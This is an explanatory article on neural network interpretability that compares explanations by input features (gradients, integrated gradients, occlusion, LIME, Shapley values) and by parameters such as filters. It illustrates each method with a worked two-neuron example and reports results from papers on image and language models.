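# Explaining neural networks by their parameters or by their input features

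## Inputs, activations and parameters: what an explanation can be made of

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its designers choose the layout, and a training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. After training, the parameters stay the same for every input. Neural networks recognise faces and voices, and scientists use them in medicine, genomics and astronomy, but their parameters are very hard to interpret. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, has 62 million parameters, with no labels to show what each one does.

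Interpretability research tries to explain what trained networks do. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to give a human explanations in understandable terms, but leaves open what those terms should be. An explanation can refer to the network's inputs, such as pixels, words or columns of a table. It can also refer to the network's parameters, or to its activations, the intermediate values it computes in turning an input into an output.

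*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the common notation f(x; θ) for a network. The input x is a list of input features, such as pixels, words or measurements, and θ is the full list of parameters. The semicolon separates the input, which changes from case to case, from the parameters, which do not. The activations are the network's intermediate values, and they depend on both x and θ.

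Input-feature space has one axis per input feature, so every photograph or sentence is a point in it. Parameter space has one axis per parameter, so the whole trained network is a single point. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) obtains this point by flattening all the weights into one long vector. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as representing information, and weights as reading it, transforming it and writing new information into the next activations.

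### A network with two neurons

All of this fits into an example small enough to work by hand. Take two input features, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons in the middle. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and passes it through ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 3)

y = 3h₁ − h₂

The input is (x₁, x₂), the activations are h₁ and h₂, and the output is y. θ consists of six numbers. The weights into h₁ are a = 2 and b = −1. The weight into h₂ is c = 1, and the bias of h₂, a constant the neuron adds regardless of the input, is d = −3. The weights from h₁ and h₂ to the output are u = 3 and v = −1.

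For the input (2, 1), the first neuron receives 2·2 − 1 = 3 and outputs 3. The second receives 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs 0, so y = 3·3 − 0 = 9.

One way to start explaining why the output is 9 is with a gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input or each parameter changes. The gradient with respect to x measures the effect of small changes to the input while the network stays fixed. Near (2, 1) only h₁ is active, so y = 3(2x₁ − x₂) = 6x₁ − 3x₂, and the input gradient is (6, −3). A small increase in x₁ raises the output by six times as much, and a small increase in x₂ lowers it by three times as much.

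The gradient with respect to θ holds the input fixed and imagines a slightly different network. Training runs on gradients of this sort, taken of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. They can also serve as explanations. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, compute the size of the loss gradient for every parameter of an image classifier in order to find the ones behind a particular mistake. For the two-neuron network, the gradients of the output come to this:

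| Parameter | Role | Value | Gradient of y at (2, 1) | Gradient of y at (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | x₁ into h₁ | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| b | x₂ into h₁ | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| c | x₂ into h₂ | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| d | bias of h₂ | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| u | h₁ into y | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| v | h₂ into y | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At (2, 1), every parameter attached to h₂ has a gradient of zero. At (0, 4), h₁ receives −4 and outputs 0, while h₂ receives 1 and outputs 1, so y = −1 and only the weights of h₂ are in use. The network has the same six parameters in both cases but uses only half of them each time. Bushnaq and colleagues base their method on the fact that larger networks also use only some of their parameters on each input. They describe two ways a parameter can go unused on a given input. A ReLU neuron may output zero, as h₂ does at (2, 1), or a set of weights may multiply activations that have no component in the direction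 those weights pick up, so the product is zero.

A more direct check is ablation, which means removing or shrinking part of the network and seeing what changes. Setting c, d and v to zero leaves the output at 9 for the input (2, 1) but changes it from −1 to 0 for (0, 4). Setting only d to zero at (2, 1), however, makes h₂ = ReLU(1) = 1 and lowers the output to 8, even though the gradient for d was zero. A gradient covers only small changes, and d would have to rise from −3 past −1 before the second neuron became active. So calling the second neuron's parameters "unused" at (2, 1) is right for the group but not for d alone. Anyone who wants to explain a network by its parameters therefore has to decide how to group them.

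*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) points out that the input gradient explains a variation in the output rather than the output itself. For a network that detects cars, it shows what would make an image more or less of a car, when the user probably wanted to know what makes it a car at all. The paper's simplest fix is to multiply each gradient by the input value. At (2, 1) that gives 6·2 = 12 for x₁ and −3·1 = −3 for x₂, which add up to 9, the full output. The paper derives this result for ReLU networks without biases. It doesn't hold at (0, 4), where the scores are 0 and −4 but the output is −1, because the remaining 3 comes from the bias, which belongs to no input feature.

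Scores of this kind are attributions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats attribution as one problem with three variants. In each, a function assigns scores for a given output, and the variants differ only in whether it scores input features, network components or training examples.

### Why people can read pixels and not weights

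In a linear model, the choice between inputs and parameters hardly matters. Hechtlinger (2016) notes in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* that such a model has exactly one parameter per input variable, and that this parameter is also the input gradient. A neural network has far more parameters than input variables, so this one-to-one match disappears. Even in the two-neuron example, the 6 that x₁ receives at (2, 1) is the product of a and u, not a parameter itself. Hechtlinger therefore proposed interpreting any model through its input gradient instead of its parameters.

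Montavon and colleagues offer definitions that support that preference. They define an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept, such as a class that the network predicts, into a domain that humans can make sense of. An explanation is the collection of features in that domain that contributed to the decision on a given example. Images and texts are interpretable domains because people can look at images and read texts. Abstract vector spaces and undocumented input features are not interpretable. Under these definitions, a list of weights cannot be an explanation unless someone first makes the weights readable, so the definitions already favour inputs over parameters.

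People can read a pixel or a word because its meaning comes from outside the network. A pixel records the red, green and blue at one spot of a photograph, whether or not the network exists. But explanations in terms of input features also assume that the person receiving them can make sense of those features, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) acknowledges. That assumption is doubtful for single pixels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) objects that a pixel's meaning is entangled with that of its neighbours, changes with brightness and contrast, and is far from a concept like "Labrador retriever". Zhang and colleagues accordingly list image patches, colours and object parts as the understandable terms for vision, and treat pixels as raw input.

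A weight has no such outside meaning. The weight of −1 that links h₂ to the output can't be interpreted without knowing that h₂ measures how far x₂ exceeds 3. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares parameters to a compiled program and activations to the computer's memory. Just as y = x + 5 is uninformative to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, a parameter can be understood only after the activations on either side of it are understood. On this view, size is a lesser obstacle. Zhang and colleagues call the source code of the Linux operating system interpretable despite its length, but that code has variable names, which a compiled binary has lost.

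Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) note in *Visualizing Weights* that researchers often display the first-layer weights of vision networks as images, which can be interpreted because those weights connect directly to the colour channels of the pixels. They give three reasons why weights in deeper layers are harder to interpret. The neurons at both ends of a weight must be interpreted first, the interactions that matter may run through several layers, and there are very many connections, including a long tail of small ones whose importance is unknown.

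Picking out the biggest weights does not solve the problem either, because a weight's size can be a poor guide to its use. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from the Transformer Circuits Thread, examines a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It multiplies the network's weight matrices together so that each "virtual weight" connects two things that can be interpreted. The largest virtual weight running directly from the text fragment "IN" to the predicted next fragment promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight appears to be a by-product of superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons. The example comes from a single tiny network.

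### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the network over all its inputs. The scores 12 and −3 are local, and so is the finding that h₂ is idle at (2, 1). The example network is small enough for a complete global explanation: y is 6x₁ − 3x₂ when only h₁ is active, 3 − x₂ when only h₂ is active, 6x₁ − 4x₂ + 3 when both are active, and 0 when neither is. Listing every case this way is impractical for larger networks, because a hundred ReLU neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns.

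Another way to seek a global explanation is to average local ones. Hechtlinger trained a network with two hidden layers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones by the words they contain, and averaged the input gradient over the 25,000 test reviews. "Excellent" had the highest average and "worst" the lowest. A crude classifier using only these averages agreed with the network on 99.6% of the reviews. This high agreement mostly shows that this particular network had learned something close to a linear function. In a network that had not, averaging would hide much of how a feature's effect varies between inputs, as in the two-neuron example, where x₁ matters greatly at one input and not at all at the other.

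These are all post hoc explanations, meaning they apply to a network that has already been trained. Intrinsic interpretability instead comes from the network's design or training. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) starts from the linear model, where the inputs have a clear meaning, each coefficient gives its feature's positive or negative effect, and the effects add up. It then lets a network compute new coefficients for each input. Because these coefficients vary with the input, they are activations in the sense used here. According to the paper, this form alone, without further constraints, makes the network no easier to interpret than any other deep network.

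*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how logical and coherent it seems to its audience, from its faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model does. Someone who had seen only the input (2, 1) might find it plausible that x₁ also drives the output at (0, 4). That explanation would be unfaithful, because x₁ has no effect there until it exceeds 2. Such errors are hard to catch in large models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers have to test faithfulness through proxies, which can lead to different verdicts across tasks and models. Researchers can see all of the model's numbers, but they cannot directly observe the account in human terms that those numbers would support.

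Braun and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly. They split a network into parts, and the parts are faithful if they sum to the network's actual parameters. Matching the network's behaviour is not enough, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. In the example, doubling a and b while halving u leaves every output unchanged.

### The question that divides the views

The disagreement over which terms to use in explaining a network is partly about what counts as understanding. Montavon and colleagues say they want functional understanding, which means characterising the model's behaviour as a black box without explaining its inner workings. Input features are the natural terms for that purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues want mechanistic understanding, an account of how the network produces its behaviour, and for them the parameters and the nonlinear functions are the objects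 that do the computing. They add that without such an account it is hard to edit a network's weights with predictable results, or to foresee how the network will behave on data unlike the data one studied.

Olah also argues that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input features, so nobody can survey a network's behaviour across it, whereas the parameters are a finite description that covers every input. He still concludes that the work has to begin with the activations, since the parameters are meaningless without them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also favours activations, because they allow better questions. A researcher can ask whether a "floppy ear" detector contributed to the label "Labrador retriever", instead of being limited to pixels and asking about the colour of a spot.

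The two-neuron network shows that correct explanations can differ widely. At (2, 1), it is true that x₁ contributed 12 and x₂ subtracted 3, and also that the weights of h₁ produced the output and those of h₂ played no part. Someone who cannot see inside the network could work out the first explanation by changing the inputs slightly and watching y, but these small changes would not reveal that h₂ was inactive, or even that the network had two neurons.

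## Explaining a prediction by its input features

Many people who act on a network's decisions, or are affected by them, want to know which inputs counted for a decision and which counted against it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that diagnoses flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu. Ribeiro et al. argue that people usually know something about the subject and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they see the reasons for it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a network's weights. The person affected by the decision also knows the inputs. A loan applicant, for example, knows her own debts and can dispute a wrong figure.

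Some methods also need no access to the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues want an explanation method to treat the model as a black box, so that it works on any classifier, including future ones, and practitioners can compare different kinds of models.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, go further and require the scores to be independent of the weights. Attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and this definition doesn't involve how the network works inside. Two networks that give the same output for every input should therefore get the same scores, a condition they call implementation invariance. For example, the two-neuron network gives the same outputs if a and b are doubled and u is halved. Training could have produced either version, so on this view any difference between their explanations is an accident of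 training.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest method uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify it by comparison with a linear model, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A linear function approximates the deep network near any one image, and its coefficients are the gradient. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, using the largest value across the colour channels. A single backward pass through the network produces the map.

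They also used these maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, although their network had learned only from labels for whole images. The top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which trained on object locations. The gradients therefore carried some information about where the objects were.

However, the gradient can be zero for a feature that strongly affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the product is still zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as an estimate of how the output would change if the feature were zero. This estimate assumes that the gradient is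 constant between the feature's current value and zero.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, drops this assumption and measures the gradient along the way. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient over the straight line from x′ to the actual input x, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has moved:

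IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the input (0, 4), gradient times input gave x₂ a score of −4, although the output is only −1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, x₂ goes from 0 to 4. The neuron h₂ stays off until x₂ passes 3, so the gradient with respect to x₂ is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and −1 for the last quarter. The average gradient is −0.25, so the score of x₂ is 4 × −0.25 = −1. The other feature, x₁, stays at 0, so its score is 0. The scores now sum to −1, which equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

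This property is called completeness, and users can check the arithmetic with it. A computer approximates the integral by summing over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of its exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

The scores depend on the baseline. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a feature at its baseline value scores zero however the network uses it. If the baseline is a black image, for example, every black pixel scores zero. The paper recommends a baseline that carries no signal and for which the network's output is near zero. For text, it uses a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual text. The paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original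 uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

### Taking features away

Occlusion covers part of the input and records how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs. One photograph showed a Pomeranian and a ball, and the network classified it as "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the classification changed to "tennis ball".

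In the two-neuron network at (2, 1), suppose we remove a feature by setting it to zero. Removing x₁ lowers the output from 9 to 0, and removing x₂ raises it to 12, so the occlusion scores are 9 and −3. They add up to 6 instead of 9 because the features interact: x₂ lowers the output only while x₁ keeps h₁ active. Interactions can also give every feature a score of zero. If a network outputs the larger of two inputs and both equal 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero. When a grey square covers part of a photograph, the network's output score may drop simply because the network never saw anything like the altered image in training, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out.

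LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes features in random combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the steps as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts missing, and run the model on each.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
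4. Fit a linear model to the results, using only a limited number of parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest, an older type of classifier made of many decision trees, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

With two features, there are four possible copies of (2, 1). The network outputs 9 with both features present, 12 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 0 with neither. If each missing feature halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting linear model has a coefficient of 10 for x₁, a coefficient of −2 for x₂ and a constant of 4/3. It predicts 9⅓ for the full input, slightly above the network's output of 9.

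Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to predictions under the name SHAP. Features arrive one at a time, and each one's value is its effect on the output at the moment it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival. For (2, 1) there are two orders. If x₁ arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 12, and x₂ then lowers it by 3. If x₂ arrives first, it changes nothing, and x₁ then adds 9. So x₁ gets (12 + 9)/2 = 10.5 and x₂ gets (−3 + 0)/2 = −1.5, which add up to 9. The general formula is

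φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features, that feature's score must not fall. LIME's usual weights break the first condition in the example above. Lundberg and Lee derive different weights that make the same linear fit produce the Shapley values.

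The drawback is the amount of computation, since M features have 2ᴹ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 features. Most implementations therefore estimate the values from a sample. To represent missing features, Lundberg and Lee average the output over the values those features could take given the ones that are present, and then usually simplify by treating the features as independent. Setting missing features to zero, as done here, is a cruder substitute.

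These are the scores that the methods give to the same prediction, y = 9 at (2, 1):

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | −3 | Change in output per unit of change in the feature |
| Gradient times input | 12 | −3 | Estimated effect of setting the feature to zero |
| Integrated gradients | 12 | −3 | Effect accumulated on the way from the baseline |
| Occlusion | 9 | −3 | Effect of removing the feature alone |
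| LIME | 10 | −2 | Coefficient of a linear fit to altered copies |
| Shapley values | 10.5 | −1.5 | Average effect over all orders of arrival |

All six agree on which feature helped and which hurt, but they can differ more in other cases. For a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

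### Eight methods as one procedure

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, had already proved conditions under which four gradient-based methods agree. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the idea to eight methods, including some that use no gradients. All eight, they show, fit a simple model g to the network f around the input x₀:

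g* = argmin over g of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

Z is the neighbourhood, a rule for generating altered versions of x₀ from random noise ξ. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f on those versions, and the procedure picks the g with the lowest average loss. In all eight methods g is linear, and its coefficients are the scores. The paper calls this local function approximation. The methods differ only in their settings:

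| Method | How it alters the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Adds random noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradient |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Output |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient |
| Gradient times input | Scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Gradient |
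| Occlusion | Singles out one feature at a time | Output |
| LIME | Zeroes random sets of features, favouring copies near the original | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Zeroes random sets of features, with Shapley weights | Output |

SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over many noisy copies of the input, C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features, and Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by a linear fit. The scheme does not cover some popular methods, such as Grad-CAM, which builds heatmaps from a vision network's internal feature maps.

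Han and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets, one for predicting life expectancy by country and one for predicting whether people with a home equity credit line would keep up their payments. They explained the predictions for 100 test cases with standard software and again with the matching settings of their own procedure, and the two sets of scores were very close. When the model was linear, plain gradients and SmoothGrad recovered its weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input recovered each weight multiplied by its input value, so their scores describe the individual case more than the model.

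The researchers also compared the methods by altering the features that each had scored as least important and measuring how much the prediction changed. A good method should pick features that barely change it. When the researchers set the features to zero, the methods that zero or scale the input did best. When they added noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. The choice of test therefore largely determined which methods did best. According to a theorem in the same paper, this happens because an explanation that fits the network well in one neighbourhood will fit badly in some other, unless the network is as simple as the model that explains it. A user has to decide which changes to the input are of interest before choosing a method.

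### From one prediction to many, and to single neurons

Hechtlinger averaged the plain gradients for single predictions over film reviews to describe the whole network, and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) uses integrated gradients to compute a score for an entire dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues instead keep the explanations separate. Their method, SP-LIME, selects a small set of predictions that together represent the model with little repetition, and shows the user an explanation of each.

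Feature visualisation describes part of a network by the input that activates it most. Simonyan and colleagues start with a blank image and change its pixels step by step to raise the score of a class such as "goose", with a penalty on large pixel values. They keep the weights fixed, whereas training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. They raise the raw class score instead of the probability, because the probability can also go up when the scores of other classes go down.

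Feature visualisation works on any neuron. For h₁ in the two-neuron network, it maximises 2x₁ − x₂ under a penalty λ(x₁² + x₂²). The solution is x₁ = 1/λ and x₂ = −1/(2λ), which has the same proportions as the neuron's weights, 2 and −1. So for a first-layer neuron, the most exciting input and the incoming weights give the same description. For deeper neurons, feature visualisation shows in pixels what the weights alone would not reveal.

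With only a simple penalty, the resulting images are mostly grey and often look unnatural. Montavon and colleagues discuss adding a second model of what realistic data look like, which makes the images sharper. But a strong model of the data can produce a convincing image of a class even where the network has learned something odd, so they advise against using one when the aim is to find a network's faults.

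Searching through real images avoids that problem. A feature map is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places. For each feature map they examined, Zeiler and Fergus collected the nine image patches that activated it most strongly. The nine patches for one map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but projecting the activations back onto the pixels showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

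Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, see two limits to describing neurons by the inputs that excite them most. A neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, and a concept can be spread over many neurons, so the input that most excites a neuron may only partly explain what it does. Large models also have millions of neurons, and there is no accepted way to choose which to examine.

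### Input attribution for language models

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generate text by giving every possible next token a probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these models the most active open area in attribution and describes why their outputs are hard to explain. A model produces a sequence, so researchers must first decide whether to explain the score of one token, the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct. The features could be tokens, sentences or entire documents. Integrated gradients requires too much computation for a model with a trillion parameters, because every point on the path needs another pass through the model. When a prompt contains worked examples, the credit may belong to a whole example.

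Once these choices are made, the older methods can be applied to language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) holds the prompt and response fixed and compares methods on six models and seven prompts. The network receives each input token as a list of numbers, its embedding, so gradient times input multiplies that embedding by the gradient of, for instance, an output token's log-probability. Occlusion masks an input token and measures the change in that log-probability.

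*From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP, a decomposition method, which is a type the two-neuron example did not cover. Decomposition methods start with the output score and pass it back layer by layer, with each neuron dividing its share among the neurons that fed it. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which splits at each junction without loss. Long answers need coarser units than tokens, so *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores each generated token against all earlier ones and then averages these scores to get scores between sentences.

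Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, propose a gradient method that needs less computation. The matrix Jₜ describes how the model's final activations change when the embedding of token t changes slightly. Computing the full matrix would take thousands of backward passes in a large model, so they choose a direction v in the final activations and compute only the length of vᵀJₜ. One backward pass gives this length for every token in the prompt. The choice of v determines what the lengths explain, which can be the score of one particular next word, the whole set of next-word probabilities, or the model's confidence.

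In one demonstration on a small LLaMA model, the prediction that a person was "liberal" traced back to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". When the model translated Dante, its prediction of "world" depended on the single Italian word "mondo", but where a phrase had no word-for-word equivalent, its prediction depended on several source words at once. The researchers also tested the scores by removing tokens, using six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families and two datasets. The scores for the whole distribution and for confidence did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each score is a length and so is never negative, which means it cannot show whether a token made a prediction more or less likely.

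In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and Bastian (2026) argue that linear approximations miss too much of how these models generate text. They add second-order terms, which capture how the gradient changes, and a measure of the information lost when a token is masked. They report that their scores are more faithful than those of existing methods, based partly on a benchmark they built.

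The results of Han and colleagues are a reason to interpret token-removal tests with some caution. *DMDIntel* (2026) ran such a test, replacing the highest-scoring tokens with blanks and measuring the drop in accuracy and confidence. On a hate-speech dataset, removing the few toxic keywords that integrated gradients picked out caused large drops in accuracy, but the method missed other tokens that mattered because of their context. A method can therefore do well on such a test and still leave out much of what the model used.

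### Where the network looked and what it did there

A common objection to all these methods is that a heatmap shows which parts of the input mattered, but not how the network used them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No set of patches can explain the label, because the colour is everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed the interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network". Better scores of the same kind would not solve this, because a method that satisfies implementation invariance must give the same result for two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. It therefore cannot show how either network computes them. Davies and Khakzar compare the approach to behaviourism in psychology, which studied stimulus and response and left out mental processes.

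Many users need to know only which parts of the input a prediction relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" came from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Users could tell from this that the classifier would fail on other text and that the headers should be removed from the training data, without knowing how the classifier combined the words. Similarly, an eye specialist checking a network that grades diabetic eye disease wants to know whether the grade is based on the lesions or on a flaw in the photograph.

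This reply assumes that the heatmap is right about the "where", and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single explanation guarantees nothing about a complex model unless its developer can vouch that the model is simple or the explanation stable. Even so, a heatmap can be a good starting point for examining a network's internals. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This made no chemical sense, but the scores did not show the cause. The researchers found it by examining the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

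## Explaining behaviour by individual weights and filters

A heatmap can show a developer that a classifier relied on the wrong part of a photograph, but not which of the network's parameters to repair. An explanation in terms of parameters identifies them. The simplest kind uses the trained network's weights as they are and picks out individual weights, or small groups of weights that the architecture already groups together.

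Levin and colleagues attributed mistakes in image classification to filters in convolutional networks. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image, or across the activations of an earlier layer, and responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. The team chose whole filters instead of single weights because earlier research had found filters that specialise in edges, shapes or textures.

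### Finding the filters behind a mistake

The method starts from an image x and its correct label y. For every parameter θᵢ it computes the size of the loss gradient:

s(x, y)ᵢ = |∂L(x, y; θ)/∂θᵢ|

The image has to come from outside the training set, because training has already brought the gradients close to zero on training images. Averaging the values within each filter gives that filter's score, sₖ.

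These raw scores are higher in the early layers for almost any image. Levin and colleagues suggest that early filters respond to edges and textures, which nearly every photograph contains, that early layers have fewer filters to share the work, and that early effects build up on their way through the network. To find the filters that matter unusually much for one image, they subtract each filter's average score over a validation set, μₖ, and divide by its standard deviation, σₖ:

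ŝₖ = (sₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

The list of these standardised scores is the image's saliency profile. In the two-neuron network, each neuron's incoming weights and bias can stand in for a filter, with a and b belonging to h₁, and c and d to h₂. Suppose the correct output is 8 at (2, 1), where the network gives 9, and 0 at (0, 4), where it gives −1. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradients have the same sizes as the output gradients calculated earlier. At (2, 1), h₁ scores (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 and h₂ scores 0. At (0, 4), h₁ scores 0 and h₂ scores (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. If these two inputs are the whole validation set, the standardised scores are 1 for h₁ and −1 for h₂ at (2, 1), and the reverse at (0, 4). The higher-scoring neuron now has the same score for each mistake, although the raw score of h₁ was almost twice that of h₂.

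To test whether high-scoring filters cause mistakes, the researchers switched them off in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and averaged the results over all the images it had misclassified in the ImageNet validation set. Switching off the 100 highest-scoring filters cut the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%. Switching off 100 random filters cut it by about 7%, and switching off the lowest-scoring filters had no effect. Confidence in the correct class was highest with about 20 filters switched off. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most mistakes, 12%. Switching off more corrected fewer, because some of the filters also help the network recognise the object.

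So the scores carry information about causes, but most of the mistakes remained. One reason may be that switching a filter off is a crude repair. The score uses the absolute value of the gradient, so it measures how sensitive the loss is to a filter, but not whether the filter's weights should go up or down. In the example, the output at (2, 1) is too high by 1. Setting a and b to zero switches off the neuron responsible for the error, but the output then drops to 0, which is too low by 8.

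Fine-tuning changes the weights more gently. For each of more than 10,000 misclassified images, the researchers froze all but a few filters and trained the network for a single step on that image. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as updating the whole network.

They also asked whether the same update would correct the same error on other images. To find such images, they compared saliency profiles by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The nearest neighbours of a misclassified image were mostly images with the same confusion or its reverse. For a Great Pyrenees that the network had labelled a kuvasz, all four closest images involved those two breeds. Neighbouring images often looked quite different. The photographs of beagles and basset hounds that the network mixed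 up were taken from a high angle or left out the legs, whose length is a major difference between the breeds.

The test drew the neighbours from ImageNet-v2, a separately collected set of photographs whose labels were not used in the update. Updating the salient filters on one image corrected more of its ten nearest neighbours than updating the same number of random or least salient filters. Neighbours tend to involve the same two classes, so almost any update towards the right class might help a little. The comparison with random filters is therefore needed to attribute the gain to the salient ones.

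### From filters back to pixels

A list of filter numbers means little to most people, so Levin and colleagues also trace the salient filters back to the image. They pick the most salient filters, multiply their scores by 100 to make an exaggerated profile ŝ′, and compute how each pixel affects the cosine distance D between the real profile and the exaggerated one:

M = |∇ₓ D(ŝ(x, y), ŝ′)|

The profile consists of gradients with respect to θ, and M is a gradient of that profile with respect to x. M therefore shows which pixels affect the filters responsible for the mistake, whereas an ordinary saliency map shows which pixels affect the class score.

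In their main example, ResNet-50 labelled a great white shark "killer whale". The map for the ten most salient filters highlighted a seal and a boat, and the researchers hid these areas one after the other:

| Version of the photograph | "Great white shark" (correct) | "Killer whale" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Seal hidden | 11.8% | 53.5% |
| Seal and boat hidden | 43.9% | 24.2% |
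| Wider salient area hidden | 58.7% | 12.9% |

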